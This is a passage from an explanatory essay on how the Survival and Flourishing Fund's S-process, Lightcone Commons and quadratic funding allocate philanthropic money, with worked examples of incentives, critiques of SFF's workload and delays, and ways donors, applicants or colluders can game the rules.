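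SFF has relaxed this principle a little. In 2025 it added a simulated panellist, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which spends according to an average of everyone's curves, weighted so that each person has equal influence. It allocated $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated panellist, although no panel of real recommenders gave it more than $170,000.

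A single enthusiast can also fund something harmful. Philosophers call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, one member's mistaken optimism is enough for the group to act. Suppose a project is harmful, and each recommender independently has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one and funding it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, with six recommenders, and about 72% with twelve. These figures are too high for a real panel, since recommenders talk to each other and the project has to beat the enthusiast's other options, but the risk still rises with the number of recommenders.

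Giving everyone a veto produces the opposite error at the same rate. If each of six people has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good project harmful, at least one will block it 47% of the time.

SFF has moved away from vetoes. An automatically generated abstract of its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement* lists veto power among that round's features, though this is weak evidence that recommenders had it. By 2021 a recommender could keep a grant off the published list but could not block the grant itself. The recommenders in that round unanimously gave up this power too, because anyone who didn't use it would have seemed to approve of every grant on the list.

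Recommenders can now publicly disendorse recommendations they object to. In 2025 at least two disendorsed a $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio, and one disendorsed $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology. Both recommendations stayed on the list. Tallinn could still have refused to pay, which is a real safeguard when one donor supplies the money. Lightcone Commons has no one with that power. Its launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, promises "no vetoes or constraints" on recommendations, and each funder controls only their own money. Lightcone can refuse to handle the paperwork for a grant, but the funder can then pay the grantee directly.

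A donor determined to fund a bad project can do so without the platform, so the lack of a veto adds less risk than it seems to. Still, a middle course looks better than either extreme. If it took four of six recommenders to block a grant, the same 10% error rates would let through about 2% of harmful projects and stop about 0.1% of good ones. That assumes all six have studied the project, which is realistic for the two or three that cause alarm but not for all 200 applications.

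### Speculation grants

An S-process round takes about six to eight months, which is too long for some projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund therefore has "speculators", chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers, who can each approve a grant alone. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval.

A speculation grant counts toward whatever the round later recommends. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, received a $20,000 speculation grant in 2025 and then a $754,000 recommendation, so it was due another $734,000. If the speculation grant is larger than the recommendation, the grantee keeps all of it. The Center for AI Safety had already received about $434,000 when the round recommended $289,000, and it did not have to return the difference.

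A speculator funds a project expecting the recommenders to like it too. If they do, the round returns the money to the speculator's budget to use again. Otherwise, the project still keeps the grant, but the speculator has less to spend. Grants approved too late for one round are settled in the next.

Speculation grants also help determine which applications are evaluated. To be guaranteed consideration in the 2026 main round, an applicant needed one by May 6, two weeks after the application deadline. Recommenders could add applications that lacked one, but this was rare. SFF says that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. That figure is little help in estimating an applicant's chances, since it leaves out applicants turned away before evaluation.

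A small grant is enough to enter the S-process. In 2025 the research organisation PIBBSS entered with a $20,000 grant and was recommended for just over $1 million. Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, according to SFF's organisers.

### Matching pledges

Since 2025, an applicant can ask to receive some or all of its SFF money as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. The applicant picks a deadline and a matching rate between 0.25x and 4x. At 2x, it must raise $50,000 elsewhere to collect all of a $100,000 pledge. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, accepted a $696,000 pledge at 0.25x, so it needed almost $2.8 million from others to collect it all. Twenty-nine organisations took pledges worth $8.83 million in total, and 22 of them chose 1x.

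SFF hopes that pledges will bring in new donors and make grantees less dependent on it. To encourage applicants to accept pledges, the algorithm assigns a higher value to projects that do, on the grounds that each SFF dollar then brings in outside money.

The value of the outside money depends on where it would otherwise have gone. Suppose Tallinn pledges to match outside donations at 1x to a project worth 3 units of value per dollar. If the donor would otherwise have spent their dollar on a holiday, Tallinn's dollar produces 6 units. If they would have given it to another charity worth 2 units per dollar, the gain is 4. If they would have supported this project anyway, the gain is 3, the same as for an ordinary grant. Lightcone Commons has dropped the automatic boost and leaves evaluators to judge each match as they would any other fact about a project.

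### Tracks and theme rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides the recommenders in its main round into a Main Track, a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. All three tracks already existed in the 2024 round (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). The Freedom Track looks for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority and to protect liberties such as free speech and privacy. The Fairness Track looks for ways AI can help people who have little power. For 2026, SFF planned on six recommenders and $10–20 million for the Main Track, and three recommenders and $2–4 million for each of the other two.

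The tracks divide the recommenders more than the applications. Applicants can flag a proposal for a specialist track, but recommenders in every track can fund any eligible application. In 2025 the Freedom Track's three recommenders directed $13.99 million, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from the entire round. The track was expected to direct $2–4 million, but advertised budgets are only estimates, because the final amount depends on Tallinn's curves over each track's recommenders.

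Adding recommenders with different outlooks makes sense under a champion rule, where one enthusiastic recommender can be enough to get a project funded. Six more recommenders with unusual views widen the range of projects that might find a champion. If every grant needed broad agreement, adding them would lead to fewer grants. They also create more chances for the unilateralist's curse, because any one of them could misjudge a harmful project and get it funded.

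In SFF's three theme rounds of 2026, by contrast, each round has its own specialist recommenders, who see only applications to that theme. The themes are climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment, which includes research into raising human intelligence. Each round has an estimated $2–4 million from Tallinn. Earlier panels may have lacked recommenders who would champion such work, and SFF says it wants to reach projects that its previous rounds may not have supported. Speculators can send an application to a theme round if they think it has a better chance there.

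### Splitting the bill at Lightcone Commons

In the worked example, A did well by letting B pay for most of Y, and donors are tempted to do the same. Investors want to be early because early money buys a larger share of a company, but Lightcone Commons observes that in nonprofit funding "everyone wants to be last". A donor who waits can let others pay for the projects everyone likes and save their own money for the ones only they care about.

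Lightcone splits the cost of a shared grant in proportion to the funders' budgets for the round. Suppose one funder has $10 million to give and would fund a project up to $100,000, while another has $2 million and would fund it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 five to one, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone. In total, the first pays about $83,000 and the second about $67,000.

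Evaluators who recommend the same project share its cost in the same way. Under this rule, A and B, who have equal budgets, split the first $100,000 of Y evenly, and B pays for the rest. X gets $250,000, Y about $178,000 and Z $172,000. A now contributes to Y, and by B's curves the outcome is better than under turn-taking but worse than when both decided blind.

The platform otherwise follows the S-process closely. Evaluators rank projects, and funders rank evaluators, fund projects directly, or do both. Rounds are meant to happen every three months, without tracks. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field, and applicants don't need an early grant to be considered. The platform also has an equivalent of speculation grants, which Lightcone calls direct grants. If a round later allocates money to a project that received a direct grant, the first dollars refill the budget of the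 person who made that grant.

When a funder changes a budget or ranking at the end, the others can respond, and the round closes only once every funder approves their own allocations. If the changes kept coming, Habryka would look for a compromise or remove a funder. Once the allocations are final, funders have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars anyone who doesn't.

### Where the rules can be gamed

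A recommender gains nothing by exaggerating, because rating a favourite at 1,000 instead of 10 only moves more of their own budget to it from everything else. The process works less well when several recommenders like the same project.

Suppose A and B again have $300,000 each. Both value project W at 10 per dollar up to $200,000 and at nothing beyond that, and each has a private favourite worth 5 per dollar throughout. If both are honest, each pays $100,000 toward W and has $200,000 left over. If B pretends to prefer the private favourite, A pays for all of W and B spends the full $300,000 on the favourite. If both pretend, W gets nothing, which is the worst result for both. This is a game of chicken, so the person more willing to let W go unfunded has the advantage.

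The temptation isn't always there. In the first example, A would do slightly worse by pretending to see no value in Y, because taking turns already lets A wait for B.

thezvi (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, holds that nobody can game the system much without it being obvious. He has been a recommender at SFF four times and credits the fund with shutting out people who try. Donors set the recommenders' budgets last, so anyone they catch can lose influence at once. I find this convincing for crude tricks and less so for W. A recommender who quietly marks down a shared favourite looks just like one who honestly thinks less of it, unless they have praised it in writing.

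Applicants have an easier trick: claiming they can use more money. Suppose a recommender values a project's first dollar at 10 and stops funding when the next dollar is worth about 3.1. If the applicant truthfully says the project can use $100,000, a curve that falls in a straight line to zero at that amount gives it $69,000. If the applicant persuades the recommender that the project could use $200,000, it gets $138,000. A recommender can protect a modest applicant by drawing a curve that stays high up to $100,000 and then drops sharply, but that amounts to choosing the grant size by hand, which the curves were supposed to make unnecessary.

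Speculators can play safe by backing organisations that the panel is certain to fund, since they get that money back. A speculator who backs an unusual project with a 40% chance of being funded can expect to recover less than half. This rewards speculators for predicting the panel's taste, although fast individual grants are partly meant to use the speculator's own. Lightcone invites funders to repay part of a direct grant when the project narrowly missed the cut, which should make unusual projects slightly less costly to back.

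Matching pledges favour applicants with reliable donors. An organisation that expects $1 million in gifts next year regardless of what SFF does can accept a pledge at a low rate and collect the boost without raising any new money.

Under Lightcone's rule, each funder's share of a project's cost depends on the budgets the funders declare. If the funder with $10 million put only $2 million through the platform and gave away the rest privately, the two funders' budgets would look equal. The richer funder's share of the project above would fall from $83,000 to $50,000, and the other would pay the difference.

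## How well has the S-process worked?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has run the S-process since 2019. The total it has granted reflects how much donors trust the method but doesn't measure how much good the grants did. The best evidence about the grants comes from recommenders who have written about the work, some of whom think the fund wastes much of its potential.

### The record since 2019

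The table adds up each year's rounds, using figures from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and, for 2025, from the fund's later announcement of its results.

| Year | Rounds | Estimate beforehand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | $1–2M | $2.0M |
| 2020 | 2 | $3.3–4.5M | $5.4M |
| 2021 | 2 | $17–22M | $19.4M |
| 2022 | 2 | $13–18M | $18.1M |
| 2023 | 2 | $19–31M | $42.3M |
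| 2024 | 2 | $6–19M | $24.0M |
| 2025 | 1 | $10–20M | $34.9M |

The seven years total about $146 million. No round fell short of its estimate, and the first round of 2023 gave out $21 million when SFF had expected $10 million. The 2023 total includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate round run by Lightcone, and about $9.7 million of the 2025 total depends on the recipients raising matching donations.

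For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20–40 million across all its rounds. The main round alone drew $63 million, almost half of it from Moskovitz. His contribution is the best evidence that an informed donor likes the results, because he could have given the money through Coefficient Giving, which already had a large AI team. However, he may also have wanted to reach projects that Coefficient does not fund.

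The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 round is the latest with a full public list. Its twelve recommenders made 88 recommendations, with a median of about $240,000 and a mean of $390,000. A typical SFF grant is therefore far larger than a Manifund regrant and far smaller than a Coefficient grant. Eight recommendations exceeded $1 million and together made up a third of the total, while 18 were below $100,000. The largest were $2.04 million for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, $1.64 million for the AI Policy Institute and $1.61 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

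Main Track recommenders directed $15.0 million, more than the planned $6–12 million, while Fairness Track recommenders directed $1.8 million, just under their expected minimum. But applications that targeted fairness, alone or together with freedom, received $14.3 million, so most of that money must have come from recommenders on other tracks.

The list also gives a rough test of the champion rule. Thirty-three of the 88 recommendations had support from only one of the three panels, apart from the occasional top-up from the simulated average panellist. They included $754,000 for SecureBio and $289,000 for MATS. If SFF had required support from two panels, these projects would have received little or nothing. The 33 recommendations took only 16% of the money, which seems a reasonable amount to spend on the extra variety.

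These figures don't measure how well the recommenders chose. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a 2026 recommender, guesses that SFF's choices achieve probably over half the value that a better system could get from the same budget. The guess is based on past rounds and how the process works, because the donors had not yet made their 2026 decisions. If it is about right, better procedures could add tens of millions of dollars' worth of value a year without any new money.

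### Thirty hours and 200 proposals

SFF told its 2026 recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the critic found that the required tasks alone took much longer. One task was to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring them from 0 to 4, which allows about 20 seconds for each. Recommenders also had to form opinions on at least 50 proposals. Spending all 30 hours on this would allow at most 36 minutes per proposal, and the 30 hours also had to cover the meetings.

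Ethan, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, the organisation that operates the fund, replied publicly to the critic. He said the round had about 200 proposals, compared with about 120 in 2025, so recommenders had about 80 more to skim but otherwise the same required workload.

The job probably never fitted into 30 hours. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2025) said he had worked well beyond the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 and still could not seriously investigate every promising application. In 2026 he again felt short of time, although he already knew the process and many of the applicants. He thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of proposals.

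The 30-hour limit is also hard to keep because donors decide each recommender's share of the budget at the end, and the critic expects that share to rise indirectly with the time a recommender puts in. Recommenders who stop at 30 hours therefore risk losing influence to those who continue.

Ethan corrected the critic on several smaller points. The critic had blamed AI for the proposals' confusing short names, but SFF staff had assigned them by hand. Applicants ask for a speculation grant on the same form as the main application, and can skip the question about why they need money quickly. A bug that stopped recommenders from finishing the skim affected three proposals, and SFF fixed it within a day of hearing about it. The critic had also complained that the software deleted notes. Ethan searched the edit log, found one note that had reverted to an older version and three that had lost text,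 and offered to help restore them.

The broader complaints have held up better. Another recommender from the same round endorsed the whole critique. A commenter used to US National Institutes of Health applications, which can run to more than 100 pages, found SFF's form much easier but noticed many near-duplicate questions. Mowshowitz considered the specific criticisms valid but still viewed SFF positively overall. I therefore give his agreement more weight than the other recommender's, since people with a grievance are more likely to write about it.

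### Reading through AI summaries

The applications were so long that the critic thinks they read none in full. Recommenders often worked from AI summaries instead. Reading 200 applications for 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, so some shortcut was unavoidable.

Users disagree about how good a shortcut this was. The critic would prefer shorter applications that recommenders actually read. Mowshowitz found that better tools, including AI tools, helped a lot in 2026, and that improvements made during the round were already saving time. He wanted more AI and more human assistants.

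I think the critic has the better case, because the S-process's champion rule works only if different recommenders notice different things. If they all read the same summary and it leaves out what is unusual about a project, the project can lose every potential champion at once. With a short form, the applicant decides what to leave out, and a recommender can ask for more.

Ethan objects that shorter forms would bring in more low-effort applications, which would compete with careful ones for attention. This is a real drawback, but SFF already guarantees consideration only to applicants who have won a speculation grant, so it has a filter that doesn't depend on the length of the form.

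### When the curves are wrong

Recommenders do not choose grant sizes directly, so a badly drawn curve can produce a grant the recommender never wanted. The critic believes this happened several times in 2026. The clearest case is the colleague whose curves all reached zero by $1.7 million, though someone who may be that colleague has since commented that the numbers made more sense in context. The critic says most of the other errors were subtler, which makes them harder to catch.

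Matching pledges seem to be the weakest part of the S-process. According to the critic, SFF explained the details only at the very end, and several recommenders probably left the settings at their defaults. The defaults can matter a great deal, because a pledge's value depends on what outside donors would otherwise have done with their money. A recommender who uses an average figure for every applicant treats an organisation that attracts new donors the same as one that collects gifts it would have received anyway. Ethan did not address this problem in his reply, but he promised to interview recommenders after the round.

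A recommender has to reduce every consideration about a project, including some that conflict, to one number, the value of the next dollar. Mowshowitz sees this as a limit that training cannot remove, and he doubts that SFF could avoid it without making an already complicated process worse.

The critic also thinks recommenders pay too little attention to what other funders will do. Good Ventures fully funds some AI safety organisations and is often happy for other donors not to fund them. If SFF supports one of these, it mostly frees Good Ventures' money for something else. The software does not highlight this, and SFF does not train recommenders to look for it. Recommenders can lower their curves to allow for it, but only if they know what Good Ventures intends, and most lack the information professional grantmakers have.

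### Five months from deadline to decision

Applications for the 2026 main round closed on April 22, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gave September as the expected date for recommendations. Ethan did not dispute the critic's figure of five months. SFF ran two rounds a year from 2020 to 2023 but has held only one main round a year since 2024, so a project that misses the deadline may wait a year for the next.

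Speculation grants make up for some of this, as Ethan pointed out. But in 2025, they had delivered only about $6.7 million of the $34.9 million by the time SFF announced its results. The rest came later or depended on matching.

The wait most harms organisations that want to hire, because a founder can't responsibly offer someone a job based on an autumn grant that may not arrive. Applicants can't predict the amount either, since even recommenders have little idea how much each applicant will get until the donors settle the budgets. In 2025 the Freedom Track directed more than three times the top of its estimate. According to the critic, SFF added to the uncertainty in 2026 with confusing new eligibility rules that were partly meant to limit how much money went to advocacy.

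### What the process rewards in applicants

After his first round in 2021, Mowshowitz listed ten things that would help an applicant win money, whether or not he approved of them. They included applying at all, asking for a lot, making a credible case that the applicant could spend it, fitting a familiar story about how the work does good, and looking competent. Knowing insiders would also help, as long as the ties weren't close enough to create a conflict of interest.

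He was describing a round with too much money. Any single recommender given the whole budget would have handed some of it back for lack of good projects, so an applicant mostly had to look better than nothing. Under those conditions, the claimed capacity of a project matters more than its quality. If a curve falls in a straight line from *v* to zero at *m* dollars, and the round stops funding when the next dollar is worth *c*, the project receives

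*m* × (1 − *c*/*v*).

Suppose a small, excellent project has *v* = 10 and *m* = $100,000, and a mediocre one that claims it can use a lot of money has *v* = 5 and *m* = $300,000. When money is plentiful and *c* is 1, the excellent project gets $90,000 and the mediocre one gets $240,000. When money is scarcer and *c* is 4, each gets $60,000. When *c* is 5 or more, the mediocre project gets nothing.

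Good applications have since become much more common. thezvi found many worthy causes in 2024 and even more in 2025, when many were growing too large for SFF to support. Asking for a lot should therefore help less than it did, unless a large influx of new money like the one in 2026 brings *c* back down.

His advice to apply still looks sound. SFF's recommenders considered about 120 proposals in 2025 and made 88 recommendations, so most of those proposals got something. But speculators, whom Tallinn or an adviser chooses, now do most of the pass-or-fail screening, so being known to someone in that circle probably still helps.

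The recipients have changed more than the network. By Mowshowitz's count, which included a Lightcone project, most of the money in 2021 went to applicants with explicit effective altruism branding in their titles. A rough count on the same basis for 2025 gives about 4%, all of it for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Lightcone. But Lightcone, whose head helped design the S-process, received the fifth-largest recommendation of 2025, $1.3 million. MIRI received the third-largest, and two of its leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were on the Main Track.

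SFF's conflict-of-interest rules seem to have worked in MIRI's case. In the 2021 round, recommenders with a conflict of interest could answer questions about an applicant but could not fund it. In 2025 nearly all of MIRI's money came from the Freedom Track, as one would expect if Bourgon and Soares stood aside. These rules stop people from voting to fund their own employer, but they don't stop a panel from thinking well of people it already knows.

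### A fund without a memory

The critic's post refers readers to *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, which compares the S-process with an ordinary foundation. A donor to a foundation sets its general direction, leaves the details to it and intervenes when it seems to be going wrong. In the S-process, recommenders compete to persuade the donor each time. The author does not claim to know which is better, and lists the advantages of foundations partly as goals that a more sophisticated S-process might reach.

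Memory is the advantage SFF most clearly lacks, a problem described under the heading *SFF has no institutional knowledge*. No one at SFF is responsible for tracking grantees from year to year, so a new panel may not know what an organisation promised last time or whether it delivered. Repeat recommenders help a little. Mowshowitz has served four times, and in 2021 Tallinn deliberately mixed experienced people with newcomers. But SFF loses their knowledge when they leave, and most of the 2026 recommenders were new to the job. A short file on each grantee's past promises and results would be an inexpensive improvement that wouldn't require changing the algorithm.

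Another advantage of foundations is that they can shape a field as well as choose among applicants. A commenter on the post cites the Rockefeller Foundation, which, as he understands it, decided to create molecular biology and did so with large sums, active recruiting and new institutions. SFF has taken some steps in this direction. In 2024 it ran a $4.1 million round solely for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms in AI chips that could verify or enforce limits on their use. The same year it set up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications. Both are small next to Coefficient's efforts to found organisations. The committee also works outside the S-process, which supports the post's argument, because SFF had to add a separate mechanism to make grants on its own initiative.

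The critic also complains that SFF can't make private grants, coordinate properly with other funders or steer grantees, but thinks a better S-process could overcome some of these problems. Part of the difficulty arises because the donors want to keep control. Recommenders who learn their budgets only at the end can't promise anyone money for next year, so they have little bargaining power.

In return, donors keep control of their giving instead of handing their judgment to an institution that may drift away from their views, an advantage the critic credits to SFF. Tallinn used that control when he moved so much money to the Freedom Track in 2025, even though it upset everyone's forecasts. Donors can also combine methods. Moskovitz now uses Coefficient for long relationships and SFF for a panel whose favourites may differ from those of Coefficient's officers.

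### Lightcone Commons' first round

Habryka's team designed Lightcone Commons with many of these complaints in mind. SFF's application form was long, but Lightcone's has only four required sections, and applicants can edit their answers after submitting them, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*. Evaluators work only on fields they know. They can recommend organisations that never applied, and the platform takes in applications from Manifund and other funders.

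Applications for the first round closed on August 23, 2026, and one of the evaluators described the outcome on November 10. The decision therefore took at most about 11 weeks, roughly half as long as SFF's main round. Lightcone plans to run a round every three months, which would make the timing easier still for applicants. But a new platform's first round is an easy test of speed, and SFF also moved faster when it had fewer proposals.

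Lightcone expected about $20 million in the first round. Manifund's estimate of $45 million for all of 2026 suggests the round went well beyond that, since the second was not due to finish until January 2027. The evaluator's November post, *Lightcone Commons: what I funded and why*, says the platform's headline numbers left out grants that recipients wanted to keep private. Private grants address one complaint about SFF, but they keep outsiders from seeing where a good part of the money went.

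This evaluator's recommendations led to about $5 million in funding. The recommended projects received $11.2 million in total, because other evaluators had recommended some of them too. By the evaluator's rough count, 53% of the $5 million went to policy, 26% to epistemics (work that helps people reason and forecast well), 17% to advocacy and 4% to AI safety work. The evaluator admits to not knowing what good safety work looks like, and backed a few safety projects because other evaluators valued them.

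The amounts for the projects named in the post range from $50,000, for a project that helps safety organisations use AI to speed up their work, to $1.24 million for Sparrow, a planned venue on the American east coast. The video team of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, was listed for $1.16 million. The named projects add up to about $5 million, so more than half of the $11.2 million probably went to organisations that asked for privacy.

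Funders pay 5% on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators. On $20 million in grants, Lightcone receives $600,000 and the evaluators $400,000. This overhead is not obviously high. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* described a simple application that took one to two hours for Lightspeed Grants, the platform's 2023 forerunner. Habryka later estimated that running that round still took around eight months of staff time, in addition to honoraria for five evaluators.

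This evaluator earned $100,000 under an incentive that SFF's process lacks. Lightcone splits a project's cost among the evaluators who recommend it, so if five with equal budgets back a $500,000 project, each earns $2,000, while a lone backer earns $10,000. The evaluator had one of the lists that differed most from the others, and heard that this was probably why so much money went to the projects on it. Paying people to find what others miss is a good way to avoid herding, but evaluators earn just as much for backing a project that the others examined and rejected for good reason.

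Paying evaluators has not solved their shortage of time. The evaluator did not know that $5 million would be given out based on the list and would have spent longer on it otherwise. The post explains most of the choices in a few sentences, and the evaluator could no longer remember the details of a $100,000 grant to a research trial at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This frankness is valuable, and a foundation's officers would rarely risk it, but the reasoning is still thin for sums of this size.

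Conflicts of interest are the bigger worry. Between 30% and 40% of the evaluator's money, about $2 million, went to people close to the evaluator or with some other clear conflict. One grant went to the research group of a former partner and another to an organisation where the evaluator works very part time. The evaluator disclosed these ties to the funders and recommended the projects anyway, believing they were good. Under SFF's 2021 rules, a recommender's colleagues would have made these decisions. Lightcone leaves them to the funders, who can reject any grant and did reject some. This protects funders who have time to check the grants, but many come to Lightcone because they lack that time.

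## How does quadratic funding divide a matching pool?

Quadratic funding divides a sponsor's matching pool according to a crowd's donations instead of the choices of a few judges. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) for sponsors who want to support public goods but don't know which ones people need.

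### The rule

Take the square root of each donation to a project, add up the roots and square the sum. If *n* donors give *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project's total is

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)².

The donors have already supplied part of *F*, and the matching pool supplies the rest. Suppose project P is a free security tool that many people use a little, and project Q is software that four research teams depend on. Each has raised $100.

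| | Donations | Sum of the roots | Total | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project P | 100 of $1 | 100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| Project Q | 4 of $25 | 20 | $400 | $300 |

One more donor giving $1 would raise P's total by $201 and Q's by $41. A project with a single donor of $100 would get no match, because squaring the square root of 100 gives the original 100.

The match can also be calculated by adding up, for every pair of donors to a project, twice the square root of the product of their gifts. P has 4,950 pairs, each adding $2, and Q has 6 pairs, each adding $50. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of donors, so popular projects quickly become expensive to match. With 1,000 donors giving $1 each, P would need a match of $999,000.

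### Why a self-interested donor gives the right amount

Suppose that when P has *F* dollars, its next dollar is worth 100/*F* dollars to each of its 100 users. Without matching, a user who cares only about their own benefit stops giving once P has $100, because the next dollar would then be worth only $1 to them. But that dollar would be worth $100 to all the users together. Funding should grow until the next dollar is worth $1 to all of them together, which happens at $10,000.

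A majority vote doesn't reliably find this amount either. It follows the median voter, but the best amount depends on the average, so a vote can leave a few people without something they need badly.

Under quadratic funding, let *S* be the sum of the roots, so that *F* = *S*². If a donor who has given *c* gives slightly more, the project's total rises by *S*/√*c* for each extra dollar. If the project's next dollar is worth *v* to that donor, they keep giving until

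*v* × *S*/√*c* = 1, which means *v* = √*c*/*S*.

When we add this up over all the donors, the right side equals 1, because the roots add up to *S*. The left side is the total value the donors place on the next dollar. So even though each donor considers only their own benefit, the project grows to the point where its next dollar is worth exactly $1 to the donors together.

Each of P's users gives $1 and total funding is $10,000, which is the right amount. If Q's four teams value their software in the same way, at 100/*F* for the next dollar, each gives $25 and total funding is $400, which is also right. P gets 25 times as much as Q because 25 times as many people benefit from P.

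### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the pool can cover every match and that donors ignore where the matching money comes from. According to Buterin and colleagues, if taxes paid for the matches and every citizen took this into account, funding could stop when another dollar would still produce about $2 of benefit. Using a philanthropist's money avoids the tax problem, but the philanthropist's budget may not cover every match.

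It also assumes that donors act independently and care only about their own benefit. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) proved in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that the rule gives a project too much if its donors care about one another. Suppose each of P's users values every other user's benefit 1% as much as their own. The benefit to the other 99 users then nearly doubles the value each user places on the next dollar, and P's total funding is $19,900 instead of $10,000.

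With a limited pool, the excess comes out of other projects' money. In an example from Miller and colleagues, one project benefits two people and another benefits a single person whose many admirers donate on their behalf. As the number of admirers grows, the second project's share approaches the whole pool. Whether this is a mistake depends partly on how one defines welfare. Miller and colleagues count only the benefit each person gets directly, to avoid double counting. That assumption needs particular care in AI safety, where most donors give largely for other people's sake.

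Donors also have to know what a project is worth to them, and each extra dollar has to be worth a little less than the one before. A half-built bridge breaks the second condition because it is worth nothing until it is finished. Buterin and colleagues suggest letting donors withdraw their pledges until the project has raised enough, so that nobody pays for half a bridge.

Finally, the proof assumes that projects do no harm. Donations don't show how many people a project would hurt. A variant of the rule lets people donate against a project and subtracts the square roots of those donations from the sum. If 20 people each gave $1 against P, their $20 would cut its total by $3,600, from $10,000 to $6,400 (80²). Buterin and colleagues think this could discourage fraud, but worry that people would use it to suppress views they dislike.

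The proof also measures value in dollars, so a person with more to spend has more influence. Buterin and colleagues set this aside by assuming that society has already distributed wealth fairly.

### When the pool is too small

Suppose the sponsor has $5,100. The full matches are $9,900 for P and $300 for Q, or $10,200 together, so the sponsor pays half of each. P gets $4,950 and Q gets $150. With the original donations, P has $5,050 and Q has $250.

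The best possible amounts were $10,000 and $400, so both projects are now underfunded. Buterin and colleagues show that if the pool can pay a fraction α of the full match, a project with many donors stops growing when its next dollar is worth about 1/α dollars to everyone combined. Here the pool pays half the match, so that value is $2. In this example donors keep giving the same amounts, and P's next dollar would be worth $1.98 to its users. Without any matching, P would have stopped at $100, with its next dollar worth $100, so half a match is still much better than none.

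*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) showed that the capped rule underfunds some projects more than others. Buterin and colleagues consider the rule roughly the best use of a limited pool because they think it underfunds every project to about the same degree. In this example, the next dollar would be worth $1.98 to P's users and $1.60 to Q's, so the sponsor should move some money from Q to P. The difference is minor here, but it grows as the pool shrinks. If the pool could pay only a twentieth of each match, P would have $595 and Q $115, and the next dollar would be worth $16.81 to P's users and $3.48 to Q's. Pasquini found that Gitcoin's pools typically covered only a twentieth to a tenth of the full match, so projects with many small donors lose the most in practice.

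*Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (Pasquini, 2022) proposes a fix in which the sponsor divides only the pool, in proportion to the full quadratic totals, and keeps the donations for the next round. If the gifts stayed the same, P would get $4,904 and Q $196, and the next dollar would be worth $2.04 in either project.

But donors would change their gifts. P's donors already control almost the whole pool, so they gain little by giving more. If nobody cares about both projects, P's donors would cut their gifts to about 17 cents and Q's would give about $21. P would then get $4,250 and Q $850, which is much further from the best split than under the ordinary capped rule. Pasquini's proof applies a condition to everyone that holds only for people who donate to every project. Under his version, a gift can also add less to a project than it costs the donor, which would be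 hard to explain to someone giving $1.

### One person with a hundred accounts

An attacker can list a worthless project, open 100 accounts and give the project $1 from each. The rule cannot distinguish this project from P, so it assigns each a $9,900 match before scaling. With Q's match, the total is $20,100. The $5,100 pool covers about a quarter of that, so P and the fake project get $2,512 each and Q gets $76. The attacker also gets the $100 back, because they own the project. The same $100 given from one account would have drawn no match.

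The attack works because splitting a gift increases the sum of the roots. If someone divides a gift of *c* equally among *k* accounts, the roots add up to *k* × √(*c*/*k*), or √(*kc*). The split gift therefore adds as much to the sum as a single gift *k* times as large.

The same sums apply to *k* real people who collude. If each gives *x* to a project they own, and the pool pays a fraction α of the match, they pay *kx* and receive α*k*²*x* + (1 − α)*kx*. Their profit is

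α*k*(*k* − 1)*x*.

In the example, α is about 0.25, *k* is 100 and *x* is $1, which gives the $2,512.

Buterin and colleagues work through a similar case in which one person poses as 20 and α is 0.1. They conclude that the person doubles their money, and that the fraud needs at least 1/α accounts, or 10, to be profitable. But they leave out the (1 − α) term of their formula, which covers the donations that the project keeps anyway. With that term included, someone who donates *x* from each of 20 accounts receives 58*x*, nearly three times what they paid, and two accounts are enough to make a profit.

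Colluders' profit also rises with the size of their gifts. Buterin pointed out in *Pairwise coordination subsidies* that two of them with enough money can take almost an entire pool. If two friends each gave $100,000 to a fake project competing with P and Q, it would take $4,853 of the $5,100 pool, leaving $240 for P and $7 for Q.

### Donors who act together

Collusion is harder for a large group of real people. Buterin and colleagues imagine 100 members who each give $1,000 to a fake project and share the proceeds equally. With α at 0.1, the project receives $1 million, so each member gets $10,000 and makes $9,000. A member who secretly gives nothing reduces everyone's payment by $199 but saves $1,000, ending up $801 better off ($792 under the full formula). Every member has the same incentive, so the collusion should fail unless somebody can check who paid.

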